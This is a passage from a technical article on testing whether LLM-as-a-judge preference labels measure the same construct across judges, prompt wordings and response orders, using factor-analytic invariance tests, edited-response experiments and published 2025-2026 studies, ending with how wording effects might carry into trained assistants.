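With choices, the steps are harder to separate. A choice shows only whether the judge's tendency fell above or below the threshold, so doubling every tendency and the threshold would leave all the choices unchanged. Suppose a second judge responds to honesty as strongly as the first, with a loading of 0.7, but has twice the residual variance, 1.02 instead of 0.51. Rescaling the total variance to 1, as the software does, reduces the second judge's loading to 0.7/√1.51 = 0.57, which makes its relation to honesty look weaker when the judge is only noisier. Using log odds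 instead of choices avoids this problem, and repeated runs can show how much noisier one judge is than another.

### How far the fit may fall

Each added constraint can only worsen the fit, so analysts need a rule for how much worsening is acceptable. Most look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the model with one in which no items correlate and is 1 for a perfect fit. They also use RMSEA, a measure of misfit per degree of freedom, and SRMR, the typical size of the residual correlations.

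*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) uses cut-offs from Chen (2007) and Rutkowski and Svetina (2014). At the metric step, CFI must change by less than 0.02 and the other two indices by less than 0.03. At the scalar and strict steps, the limits are 0.01 for CFI and 0.015 for the others.

In *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026), a media-literacy scale passed invariance tests between the United States and Singapore. CFI changed by 0.003 with equal loadings and by 0.008 with equal intercepts. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared male and female respondents simulated by a language model. CFI fell from 0.954 to 0.953 with equal loadings and then to 0.932 with equal intercepts. The second drop is about twice the usual limit. The study reports limited evidence for scalar invariance but still counts its hypothesis as supported,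 which seems generous.

The same study shows why analysts prefer CFI to significance tests. Constraining the loadings to be equal raised chi-square by 37 for 19 degrees of freedom, which, taken at face value, is significant at the 5 per cent level, but CFI barely changed.

Differences that matter can also have little effect on CFI. Suppose two judges each label 1,000 pairs, all loadings are 0.7, the constructs are uncorrelated, and only the intercept for "less dishonest" differs, by 0.2. If we treat the judges as separate groups, chi-square rises by about 26 and CFI falls by about 0.007, which is small enough to pass the invariance test. But on an evenly matched pair, one judge would choose a given response 50 per cent of the time and the other 39 per cent. With six constructs instead of three, CFI would fall by only half as much, because the same shift would be a smaller part of the model.

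If the intercepts of all three honesty principles shifted by 0.2, the fit would not change, because the shift would appear as a difference in average honesty between the groups.

### The same response pairs for every judge

That explanation makes sense in a survey, where one country may really have a higher average than another. It makes less sense when all the judges label the same response pairs, because the differences in honesty within those pairs are the same for every judge. An analyst can therefore hold the average and spread of each construct equal across judges. A shift shared by all the honesty principles then counts as a difference between judges.

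Using the same pairs also violates the standard test's assumption that the groups are independent. The labels resemble answers from one group of people on two occasions, so the analyst needs a repeated-measures model. For two judges and nine principles, the analyst fits a single model to a table with one row per response pair and 18 columns, one for each combination of judge and principle. Each judge has its own factors for the three constructs, and these correlate across judges. The residuals for the same principle may also correlate across judges, because something peculiar in a response may affect both judges' labels in the same way. The analyst then sets the loadings, thresholds and residual variances equal across judges, one step at a time. Comparing two prompt formats with one judge requires the same kind of model.

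Treating judges as independent when they rate the same pairs can hide a real difference between them. Suppose two judges each choose the more cautious response about half the time but disagree on 300 of 1,000 pairs. Judge 1 makes the cautious choice on 170 of those 300 and judge 2 on the other 130, so their overall rates differ by 4 percentage points. A test that treats the judges as independent gives p = 0.07, while McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs on which they disagree, gives p = 0.02.

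With enough data, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. If two judges labelled 180,000 pairs, about as many as in the 2022 Constitutional AI study, and disagreed on 30 per cent of them, a difference of 0.3 percentage points would be significant, but few developers would care about it. It is more useful to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, such as 3 percentage points on evenly matched pairs, and then check whether the uncertainty interval stays within that limit.

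### When a threshold carries information

With the random coding used so far and a balanced order, every judge chooses the response designated X about half the time, so every threshold is zero. A test for equal thresholds would therefore pass by construction, even if one judge always preferred the cautious response and another always preferred the bold one.

Thresholds become informative when a label of 1 has a fixed meaning, such as "chose the more cautious response". Human annotators or a preset rule should decide which response is more cautious, because using a judge's opinion would build that judge's bias into the coding. Like coding by the human choice, this coding changes the ordinary correlations between principles, so the analyst should still use the random coding to study factors.

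Suppose a principle loads 0.7 on honesty and the total variance is 1. The residual variance is then 0.51 and its standard deviation is 0.714. For a pair with an honesty difference of C, the probability of choosing the cautious response is

P = Φ((0.7C − τ) / 0.714)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the threshold. On an evenly matched pair, C = 0. With a threshold of zero, the probability is 50 per cent. With a threshold of 0.3, it is Φ(−0.42), or 34 per cent.

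The table compares this shift with a drop in the loading from 0.7 to 0.5. C averages zero and is positive when the cautious response is the more honest one.

| Honesty difference C | Loading 0.7, threshold 0 | Loading 0.7, threshold 0.3 | Loading 0.5, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 8% | 28% |
| 0 | 50% | 34% | 50% |
| +1 | 84% | 71% | 72% |
| All pairs | 50% | 38% | 50% |

The threshold shift and the lower loading have nearly the same effect when the cautious response is one standard deviation more honest, but they differ on other pairs. The threshold shift reduces cautious choices on every pair, so an assistant trained on these labels would learn to be less cautious. The lower loading makes the labels less accurate in both directions but doesn't favour either kind of response overall.

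### Partial invariance

Often only some principles behave differently. If "less unhelpful" is the only one of the nine principles whose threshold changes with a new judge, the analyst can let that threshold vary and keep the rest equal. Researchers call this partial invariance. A common rule of thumb requires at least two items per factor with equal loadings and thresholds, so that the factor keeps the same meaning in both groups. The running example has three principles per construct, so one principle in each construct can differ.

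Which principle appears to be the exception depends on the model's other assumptions. Suppose the thresholds for "more honest" and for the person form are both 0.2 higher for one judge than for the other, while the threshold for "less dishonest" is the same for both. If average honesty may differ between judges, the simplest solution is a lower average for the judge with the higher thresholds, with "less dishonest" as the exception. But both judges labelled the same pairs, so the average should be held equal. This gives the correct result, that the thresholds for the other two principles differ.

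Analysts usually look for exceptions by releasing the constraint whose removal most improves the fit, then repeating. This can pick up chance differences, so they should check the released parameters on user messages they left out of the search. A pattern among the exceptions is more interesting than any single one. For example, if the parameters for all three negative principles differ between judges and the others don't, the judges probably differ in how they handle negative wording.

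### Prompt changes that should not matter

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, come close to an invariance test across prompts. They took the scoring prompts of existing benchmarks and made three variants of each, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Seven judge models then scored texts and images. For prompt variant p and response j, the probability of a score of at least k is

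P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

A response has the same quality θ under every variant, but each variant has its own discrimination α, which works like a loading, and its own thresholds β. A preference label has only two values, so it needs one threshold. In this notation, the loading of 0.7 and threshold of 0.3 from the worked case become an α of about 1.7 and a β of about 0.43.

A standard invariance test would now constrain α and β to be equal across variants and measure the loss of fit. Choi and colleagues instead calculate how much θ varies among responses with the same score, and how much this variance changes from prompt to prompt. They accept a coefficient of variation below 0.10 and require at least 70 per cent of the variance in estimated quality to reflect real differences rather than uncertainty.

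On summaries, 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion met both standards. None did on images, where the coefficient ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. The image judges still had high reliability (0.80 or more), so a judge can consistently separate good from bad under one prompt and still be sensitive to small changes in that prompt.

More detailed instructions often helped. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a dialogue was, they lowered the coefficient from 0.28 to 0.10, and it fell to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned step by step. But reasoning raised the coefficient for GPT-4o-mini on all five dialogue criteria.

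The coefficient measures invariance indirectly, because a variant that made a judge uniformly stricter would move all its thresholds but could leave the spread of quality within each score much the same. Comparing the α and β values would be more direct. Choi and colleagues also leave out larger rewordings, which they regard as new instruments that need their own test. By that standard, "less dishonest" is a different instrument from "more honest", and a developer can't assume the two have equal parameters.

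Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) use larger rewordings in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They study steering, which changes a model's internal activations so that its answers emphasise a chosen value. To check their judge, DeepSeek-Chat, they had it compare answers from two steering methods on 50 items. They asked which answer placed more emphasis on the value, which expressed it more strongly, or which prioritised it more. Each result is the majority of three calls, and the order of the answers was randomised again for each phrasing.

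The judge preferred the corrected method on 40, 48 and 66 per cent of the items. These rates correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.05 and −0.41, which span about two thirds of a standard deviation, more than twice the shift in the worked case. The thresholds are informative here because the label always means "chose the corrected method".

These figures are imprecise because they are based on 50 items. The reported agreement between phrasings implies a p-value between about 0.007 and 0.02 for the difference between 40 and 66 per cent, before correcting for the three comparisons. Pan and colleagues chose the items so that equal numbers favoured each method in earlier results, so the rates can't show which method is better, but they can show an effect of phrasing.

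Agreement on individual items is a greater concern. Each pair of phrasings led to the same choice on 46 to 60 per cent of the items, and given the overall rates, chance alone would produce agreement on 47 to 50 per cent. The three phrasings may therefore have had almost nothing in common on these items, yet comparing their thresholds assumes that they measure the same thing. Pan and colleagues describe the agreement as similar to the 59 per cent between DeepSeek and GPT-4o, but that figure comes from judgments with three outcomes, including ties, where chance agreement is only about 33 per cent. Without ties, the two models agreed on 73 per cent.

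It is hard to attribute the result to phrasing alone. The methods emphasised the chosen value to nearly the same degree, so the judge may have been guessing on many items. Each phrasing also had its own instruction for the answer format. In addition, "emphasise" and "prioritise" differ slightly in meaning, since an answer can discuss one value at length and then give priority to another.

Response order effects are easier to interpret, because swapping two responses can't change what a principle means. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare responses to 194 prompts. Every judge saw every pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. The judge's choice changed with the order in 55.4 per cent of cases overall and 78.8 per cent for Gemma.

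Random noise alone can't produce reversals more than half the time, so part of the effect must be systematic. The judges chose the first response 77.8 per cent of the time, which implies that in nearly all the reversals they chose the first response both times. Response X has a threshold of about −0.77 when it comes first and +0.77 when it comes second. This difference is five times the shift in the worked case, but it cancels out in the average when the order is balanced.

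These models date from 2024, and other judges do better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 32.0 per cent of choices for the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and 11.7 to 14.7 per cent for the MiniMax models. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones reversed their choices less often (r = −0.96), but all of them reversed some.

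### Replacing the judge

To compare judges, the analyst has to hold the responses fixed, because differences in response quality can otherwise look like differences between judges. Awuni and colleagues studied whether judges favour responses from their own model family. One measure of this bias is a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others. By this measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 percentage points and the Yi judge almost none. But Qwen also wrote the best responses and Yi the worst, and the measure correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's responses.

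Comparing how different judges treat the same responses removes this problem. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's responses 62.0 per cent of the time, while the other three judges did so 54.4 per cent of the time. Responses from all four families got more support from their own family's judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The threshold for choosing a response therefore depended partly on whether the judge and writer came from the same family. When both responses come from the same assistant, as they often do in AI feedback, a preference for that assistant's family would favour neither.

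Familiarity may explain some of the effect. Text from a judge's own model family was easier for it to predict, and the family coefficient fell by 61 per cent when the team controlled for predictability. The team treats this drop as descriptive, not as proof of a cause.

Yang and colleagues studied the effect of replacing one judge model with another, using Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of MiniMax M2. They compared neighbouring models in each series on four datasets with McNemar's test. After correction for 18 tests, only the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters differed significantly, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, the larger of the two raised accuracy from 46.3 to 61.7 per cent. No neighbouring MiniMax releases differed significantly in accuracy.

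Despite that result, the MiniMax releases may not be interchangeable. Two judges that each match the human choice on 80 per cent of pairs may make their mistakes on entirely different pairs, in which case they disagree on 40 per cent. McNemar's test would find no difference in accuracy, because each judge would be right on half of those disagreements. Yang and colleagues argue that accuracy alone can't identify why results change with a new judge, which may be more capable, have different biases or give answers that are harder for the software to read.

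A follow-up by Zhang and Yang (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separates three kinds of change. They model the score that judge version v gives to an object x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

where z(x) contains assessments such as soundness and novelty, w contains their weights, b is an offset and g converts the result to a score. A change in b moves all the objects up or down, like a threshold. A change in the direction of w alters their order, like a change in the relative size of loadings. If g becomes nearly flat, different objects get the same score.

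They compared the old and new versions of three open models on machine-learning research proposals. A negative shift means the new version was more lenient.

| Change of judge | Average shift, in standard deviations | Rank correlation, old and new | Change in the top 30% | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.33 | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.11 | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
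| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.45 | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen case as mainly a shift in the average score, which is only partly convincing because more than a third of the top proposals changed. Some of this change may be noise, since each version scored most proposals only once and at a temperature above zero. Mistral's average is even more misleading. Calling the new version lenient would miss that it had mostly stopped distinguishing between proposals, giving 93 per cent of them the same score.

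The Mistral case also contains the clearest interaction between wording and judge. When the researchers paraphrased the prompt, the standard deviation of the new version's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, while the old version's scores did not change. A developer who tested the paraphrase with the old judge would have concluded that wording made no difference. The problem was also specific to the task. The new version still distinguished good from bad examples of code review, so invariance on one kind of material does not guarantee it on another.

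These were scores for single proposals. A judge that must choose between two responses can't give both the same score, so a loss of discrimination would appear as a low loading or a stronger dependence on position.

### What a failed test can mean

Invariance failed in earlier work that gave human questionnaires to language models. Contreras summarises a 2023 study by Dorner and others, in which three models answered a personality inventory. The models agreed with both statements and their opposites, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. Their answers also lacked the five-factor structure of human answers. The fit was far below acceptable levels, even on scales with good internal consistency.

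Sühr and colleagues conclude that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. They also warn against relying on similar averages. Human averages on a five-point scale are often near the middle, and a model that gives the same answer to every item also averages near the middle once the researcher has rescored the reversed items. Likewise, if two judges both choose X half the time, that doesn't show that their choices measure the same construct.

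*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) points out that good fit and invariance are hard to achieve even across human populations, and calls it "trivial and irrelevant" to use them as indicators of a model's capability. This is a fair objection to ranking models by fit, but it has less force for judges. A developer who replaces one judge with another assumes that their labels mean the same thing, and that assumption requires invariance.

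A principle can fail an invariance test for two main reasons. The judges may read the wording differently, for example if only one of them takes "honest" to include volunteering awkward facts. Or the prompt format may add a bias, such as one judge preferring the symbol (A). If the more cautious response appears as (A) more often, either problem could produce the same threshold shift of 0.3.

The pattern of shifts across principles gives some indication of the cause. A shift in all nine suggests an effect of the format, or a judge that is more cautious in general. A shift in only the three honesty principles suggests that the judge reads honesty differently, and a shift in only the three negative principles suggests trouble with negation. These inferences can be wrong, however. For example, a judge could prefer (A) more strongly when a principle is hard to understand, as negatively worded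 ones may be, and this format bias would then look like a problem with negative wording.

Human labels can narrow the possibilities. Choi and colleagues compared the judges' quality estimates with human scores. For one set of summaries, every judge's estimates rose steadily with the human scores, though at different rates. They interpret this as the judges measuring the same quality on different scales. For some images, the estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose, which suggests that the judges were assessing something else.

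Neutral additions to the prompt can also provide evidence. Zhang and Yang gave two pairs of judge versions the same facts about each proposal, to test whether the versions disagreed because they knew different things. The gap between versions changed by only 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers also tried a packet of irrelevant facts in the same layout, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of the real facts. They attribute the small change to the packet's layout. Without the irrelevant packet for comparison, they might have attributed the change to the real facts.

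## Confirming a wording effect by experiment and deciding what to do with the principle

A wording factor in preference labels may reflect a tendency to choose shorter responses, refusals, or whichever response the judge prefers overall. To find out which, the analyst needs evidence from outside the labels, such as measured features of the responses, human judgments, and responses edited to change one feature at a time.

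### Relating the wording factor to features of the responses

Subtracting each response pair's log odds under "more honest" from its log odds under "less dishonest" isolates the wording effect if both principles load equally on honesty. Honesty then cancels out, leaving the wording factor plus noise. Averaging the differences across all three constructs reduces the noise.

Suppose again that every principle loads 0.7 on its construct and only the negative ones load 0.4 on a wording factor, and that this factor correlates at 0.8 with how much shorter response A is than response B. The difference for honesty has a variance of 0.16 + 0.35 + 0.51 = 1.02 and correlates with relative shortness at 0.4 × 0.8 / √1.02 = 0.32. The average of the three differences has a variance of 0.16 + 0.86/3 = 0.45, so its correlation rises to 0.48.

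If the two principles load differently on honesty, the difference still partly reflects honesty. The analyst should therefore repeat the calculation on pairs that human annotators consider equally honest.

A program can count words, list items and hedging phrases, but a person or model has to read the response to assess refusal and tone. *JudgeProfile* (2026) has a judge model compare responses on 87 attributes, one at a time, and asks which response has more of the attribute, not which is better. In a study of principles, a different model from the judge should make these comparisons, so that the two don't share quirks.

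The meaning of a correlation depends on the construct. Length has little to do with honesty, so a correlation with length suggests a method effect. A correlation with hedging is harder to interpret because admitting uncertainty is part of being honest, and "less dishonest" may lead the judge to pay more attention to that part. But if the judge also favours hedged responses under "less unhelpful", the negative phrasing is a more likely cause.

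Human labels should come from people who were asked about the construct. General preference data are a poor substitute because surface features alone can partly predict the labels. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), predictors that used only length, punctuation and short sequences of letters matched 54.7 to 67.4 per cent of the labels in four public datasets of response pairs, with the highest figure for the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with people partly because both react to length. It is safer to ask annotators which response is more honest, and to have some of them choose under each wording of the principle.

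### Searching for features that nobody suspected

The analyst may not know which features to measure. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) extracted features automatically from 27,734 response pairs judged by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They converted each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and took the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference using a few of 32 possible features.

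GPT-5.1 wrote a description of each feature from the five pairs where that feature was strongest. A second model then read up to 100 other pairs and picked the response in each that better fitted the description. A description passed if these choices matched the feature's values well enough, and 18 of the 32 did.

The team estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning after adjusting for length. Claude favoured responses that fulfil a potentially sensitive request about four percentage points less than people did. All three judges favoured concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way.

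These features explain only part of the judges' choices. When the team used them to predict which response a judge would choose, the area under the curve was 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from a network trained on the judge's own choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those 32 features had a reliable description. An analyst may therefore be able to predict a wording effect well without being able to describe it.

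The results for Reddit threads on legal and academic advice need more caution. GPT-5.1 agreed with the human preference only about 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The judge may have disagreed with Reddit users' preferences that often, but reversed labels in the data would produce the same result.

Wedgwood and colleagues asked for overall preferences without naming a principle. To study wording, the analyst could estimate each feature's effect separately under each of the nine principles. A feature that matters under the three negative principles but hardly at all under the others would be a good candidate for the wording factor. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a useful step: it tests candidate explanations on edited responses before accepting them. From 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, it found six suspected biases, including redundant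 elaboration and quantified uncertainty.

### Changing one thing at a time

Correlations can't confirm a wording effect, because longer responses also tend to differ in other ways, such as being more complete and more hedged. Researchers can test for the effect directly by editing a response and asking the judge to compare the two versions under each wording. Some edits change only the construct, for example by inserting a false statement, while others change only an irrelevant feature, such as length or formatting.

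The table shows how often the judge should choose version A in the running example, if the wording factor depends on length.

| Difference between the versions | "More honest" | "Less dishonest" |
|---|---|---|
| A is more honest by one standard deviation | 84% | 88% |
| A is shorter, and the two are equally honest | 50% | 75% |
| A is more honest but longer | 84% | 69% |

Both principles pass a test that changes only honesty. The wording effect appears when length changes. With 200 pairs that vary in length, the 25-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points.

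Editing can introduce unintended differences, because a model asked to lengthen a text may also polish it. To reduce this problem, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite a response to add a feature such as verbosity, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of rewriting should be present in both.

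The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) and had three people judge each pair. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. The three LLM judges, all from 2025 or earlier, preferred the more sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. The human labels are needed to check whether an edit that should be irrelevant really is.

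The analyst can also edit the principle and keep the responses fixed. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), changing a safety policy from strict to lenient reversed 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts, depending on the judge. Moving an exception to another place in the policy, which should not affect the verdicts, reversed 6 to 9 per cent. Listing the conditions for "safe" before those for "unsafe" made three judges more likely to answer "safe", though the effect was barely significant for two of them.

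Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied the response in one test and the criterion in another. In the first test, they had Mistral-7B write one response that met a medical criterion and one that violated it. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly changed its verdict in only 37.7 per cent of 493 cases. In the second, they reversed the criterion and kept the response, and the verdict changed in 16.8 per cent of cases for responses written by Gemma and 32.2 per cent for those written by Llama.

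The judge may be more sensitive than these figures suggest. A response that never mentions a drug fails both a criterion that requires recommending it and one that requires advising against it, so the same verdict can be right both times. The team checked the edits by hand but doesn't report independent human verdicts on the edited criteria.

### Whether judges register a change in the construct

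Chen and colleagues provide better evidence because people decided which edits should matter. Their construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example by changing "some" to "all", and others strengthened the claim, for example by removing a hedge. Control edits changed only format, register or clause order.

Three annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited. They confirmed the intended change in 246 of the 288 construct edits, and 96 of the 190 control edits remained usable. Seven judge models then graded the sentences. The researchers set a cut-off for each judge so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90 per cent of control edits, which keeps an erratic judge from being mistaken for a sensitive one.

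On average, the seven judges changed their verdicts on 5.5 per cent of control edits and 31.9 per cent of construct edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56.1 per cent, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3 per cent. All seven detected wider scope more often than greater strength (38.3 against 26.2 per cent on average). Removing a hedge changed only 21.0 per cent of verdicts.

This is worrying for honesty principles, because a response that drops a necessary "may" misstates what is known. But the judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, and they graded single sentences, which is probably harder than choosing between the original and the edited version. Coarse grades may also explain some of the missed changes, since one judge's grades allowed only two usable cut-offs.

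The control edits were as hard to write as the construct edits. The first attempts to lengthen sentences added phrases such as "as is well known", which are themselves claims, and the annotators found that 67.4 per cent of 46 items had changed in meaning. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 10.9 per cent, but the annotators still disagreed so often that the study dropped both kinds of lengthening edit. An analyst who suspects that wording affects a judge's reaction to length will especially need human checks on the length edits.

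### Five ways to handle a principle that fails

If the experiments confirm that two wordings give different labels, the developer has several options.

| Choice | Main cost | Sign in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the principle | New labels and tests, and the meaning may shift | Only one sentence deviates, and people read the new version the same way |
| Balance positive and negative forms | Some awkward sentences, and a one-sided effect is only halved | The two forms pull in opposite directions |
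| Average labels over wordings | One call per wording for every pair | The wordings deviate on different pairs, and people treat them as equivalent |
| Drop the principle | Loss of anything only that principle covers | Labels don't follow construct edits under any wording |
| Keep both wordings as separate principles | A longer constitution, with possible conflicts | People also choose differently under the two wordings |

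If only one judge has trouble with the wording, a case of partial invariance, replacing that judge may be cheaper than changing the constitution.

*Rewriting* suits a principle such as "less unhelpful", which is awkward and has an obvious alternative. Clifford and colleagues automate it with a prompt that shows a language model the comparisons where a principle gave the wrong result and those where it gave the right one. The model must reword the principle to fix the wrong results without changing the right ones, and it may add context or exceptions. This can improve agreement with the annotations, but an exception changes what the principle requires. The developer should test the new version on other response pairs and have people compare its meaning with that of the old one.

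*Balancing* the two forms removes only half of the wording effect if the positive forms have none. Taking half the labels from each form lowers the average wording loading from 0.4 to 0.2, whereas using only positive forms would lower it to 0. Balancing works better if the positive forms load −0.4 on the same factor, because the two effects then cancel.

The effect of dropping principles is hard to predict. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained one model on 58 Anthropic principles and another on 15 they had selected from these. The model trained on the smaller set did better on a jailbreak test (0.679 against 0.580) and slightly worse on a misuse test (0.688 against 0.700). Because they trained only one model on each set, the comparison doesn't show what removing a particular principle would do.

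*Keeping* the difference makes sense when the wordings measure different things. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026), four models often put the same item in different classes depending on whether the rubric called for a literal or a pragmatic reading. An average of such labels would measure neither reading. The same may be true of "honest" and "not deceptive", and the decision should depend on how people choose on the pairs where the judge's labels differ.

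### What averaging leaves in

Averaging over wordings reduces only the effects that differ between them. Suppose each label tendency is the sum of four independent parts: honesty (variance 0.49), a pull towards longer responses that is the same under every wording (0.09), an effect specific to that wording (0.16), and noise (0.26). Averaging over k wordings divides the last two variances by k and leaves the first two unchanged.

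| Wordings averaged | Honesty | Shared pull towards length | Wording-specific effects | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 9% | 16% | 26% |
| 3 | 68% | 13% | 7% | 12% |
| 9 | 78% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

The labels become a better measure of honesty, but the shared pull makes up a growing share of what remains. A shared misreading, such as taking "honest" to mean "hedged", would have the same effect. Averaging also helps less than the table suggests when the wordings share a wording factor, as three negative wordings might.

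Chen and colleagues prove that a judge's stability places no limit on its sensitivity to the construct, so combining repeated judgments to make its verdicts more stable need not make them more sensitive. They say they tested this with ensembles, but their main results include no figures for the ensembles.

For a dataset the size of the one in the 2022 Constitutional AI study, labeling each pair with three wordings would take about 550,000 calls instead of 183,000. Drawing one wording at random for each pair keeps the total at 183,000. The individual labels are noisier, but the model trained on them still learns from a mixture of wordings.

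### Whether the effect survives training

A wording effect in the labels matters to users only if it changes the trained assistant. Some of the effect may disappear when the preference model is trained, because unrelated quirks of single pairs act mostly as noise. But the model can learn a pattern that recurs across many responses, such as a bias towards short answers. Reinforcement learning then optimises for high scores from that model, which could exaggerate even a weak bias.

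Bharadwaj and colleagues found signs that reward models both transmit and exaggerate the human preferences they are trained on. In training pairs where only one response contained jargon, people had chosen that response just 54.4 per cent of the time. Yet the trained models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the edited jargon pairs.

They then added training pairs in which they marked the response with the exaggerated feature as worse. The average gap between models and people in how often they favoured such responses fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This shows that changing the labels can change the trained model. A wording effect would probably have less influence, because the added pairs targeted the biases directly.

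The closest study for written principles is the second stage of *C3AI*. Kyrychenko and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3-8B and trained two assistants on 11,230 conversations about harmlessness, one with principles drawn from the 58 and the other from the 15. Both assistants and the untrained baseline answered 300 new messages. Llama-3-8B then judged each assistant's responses against the baseline's under each of the 58 principles.

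On average, the two assistants won only 45.5 and 45.9 per cent of these comparisons. For the assistant trained on 58 principles, eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates (55 to 63 per cent) were negatively framed, and eight of the ten with the lowest (23 to 35 per cent) were positively framed. This reverses the label-stage result, in which positively framed principles matched human choices more often. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that specific prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract ideals.

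But the gap doesn't show that negative principles train models better. The judge compared the same 300 response pairs under every principle, so the win rates differ only because it labeled the same text differently. The principles also differed in content. A more reserved assistant would do well under the principle about not giving medical advice (0.620) and badly under the one about being friendly (0.257), however they were phrased.

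The ten highest win rates average 28 points more than the ten lowest, but the judge's sensitivity to wording could also produce a gap of this size. Reordering the adjectives "helpful, honest, and harmless" alone moved the win rate by 24 points. The results come from a single judge, so they don't show how much of the pattern another model would reproduce.

Each selected principle supplied about 750 training labels in the set of 15 and about 190 in the set of 58, so comparing the two assistants gives a little evidence about the effect of extra labels. With the smaller set, the win rates of four positive principles that belong to both sets changed by between −3.7 and +0.3 points, while those of the four negative principles about cultural sensitivity rose by 3.0 to 5.7 points. However, a negative principle about making few assumptions gained 4.0 points although it wasn't in the smaller set, so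 the gains may reflect a general change in the assistant's style. Most of these changes are also small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 300 messages.

A clean test would train assistants from the same starting model on the same response pairs, using labels produced with the "more honest" wording for some assistants and the "less dishonest" wording for others. Each wording would need several training runs, because two runs can differ even with identical labels. People would judge how honest the assistants' answers are, and a program would measure the answers' length. If the two wordings produce different labels but the resulting assistants behave the same, the developer can leave the principle as it is. If the assistants trained on "less dishonest" labels consistently give shorter answers that are no more honest, the wording effect has carried over from the labels to the assistants.
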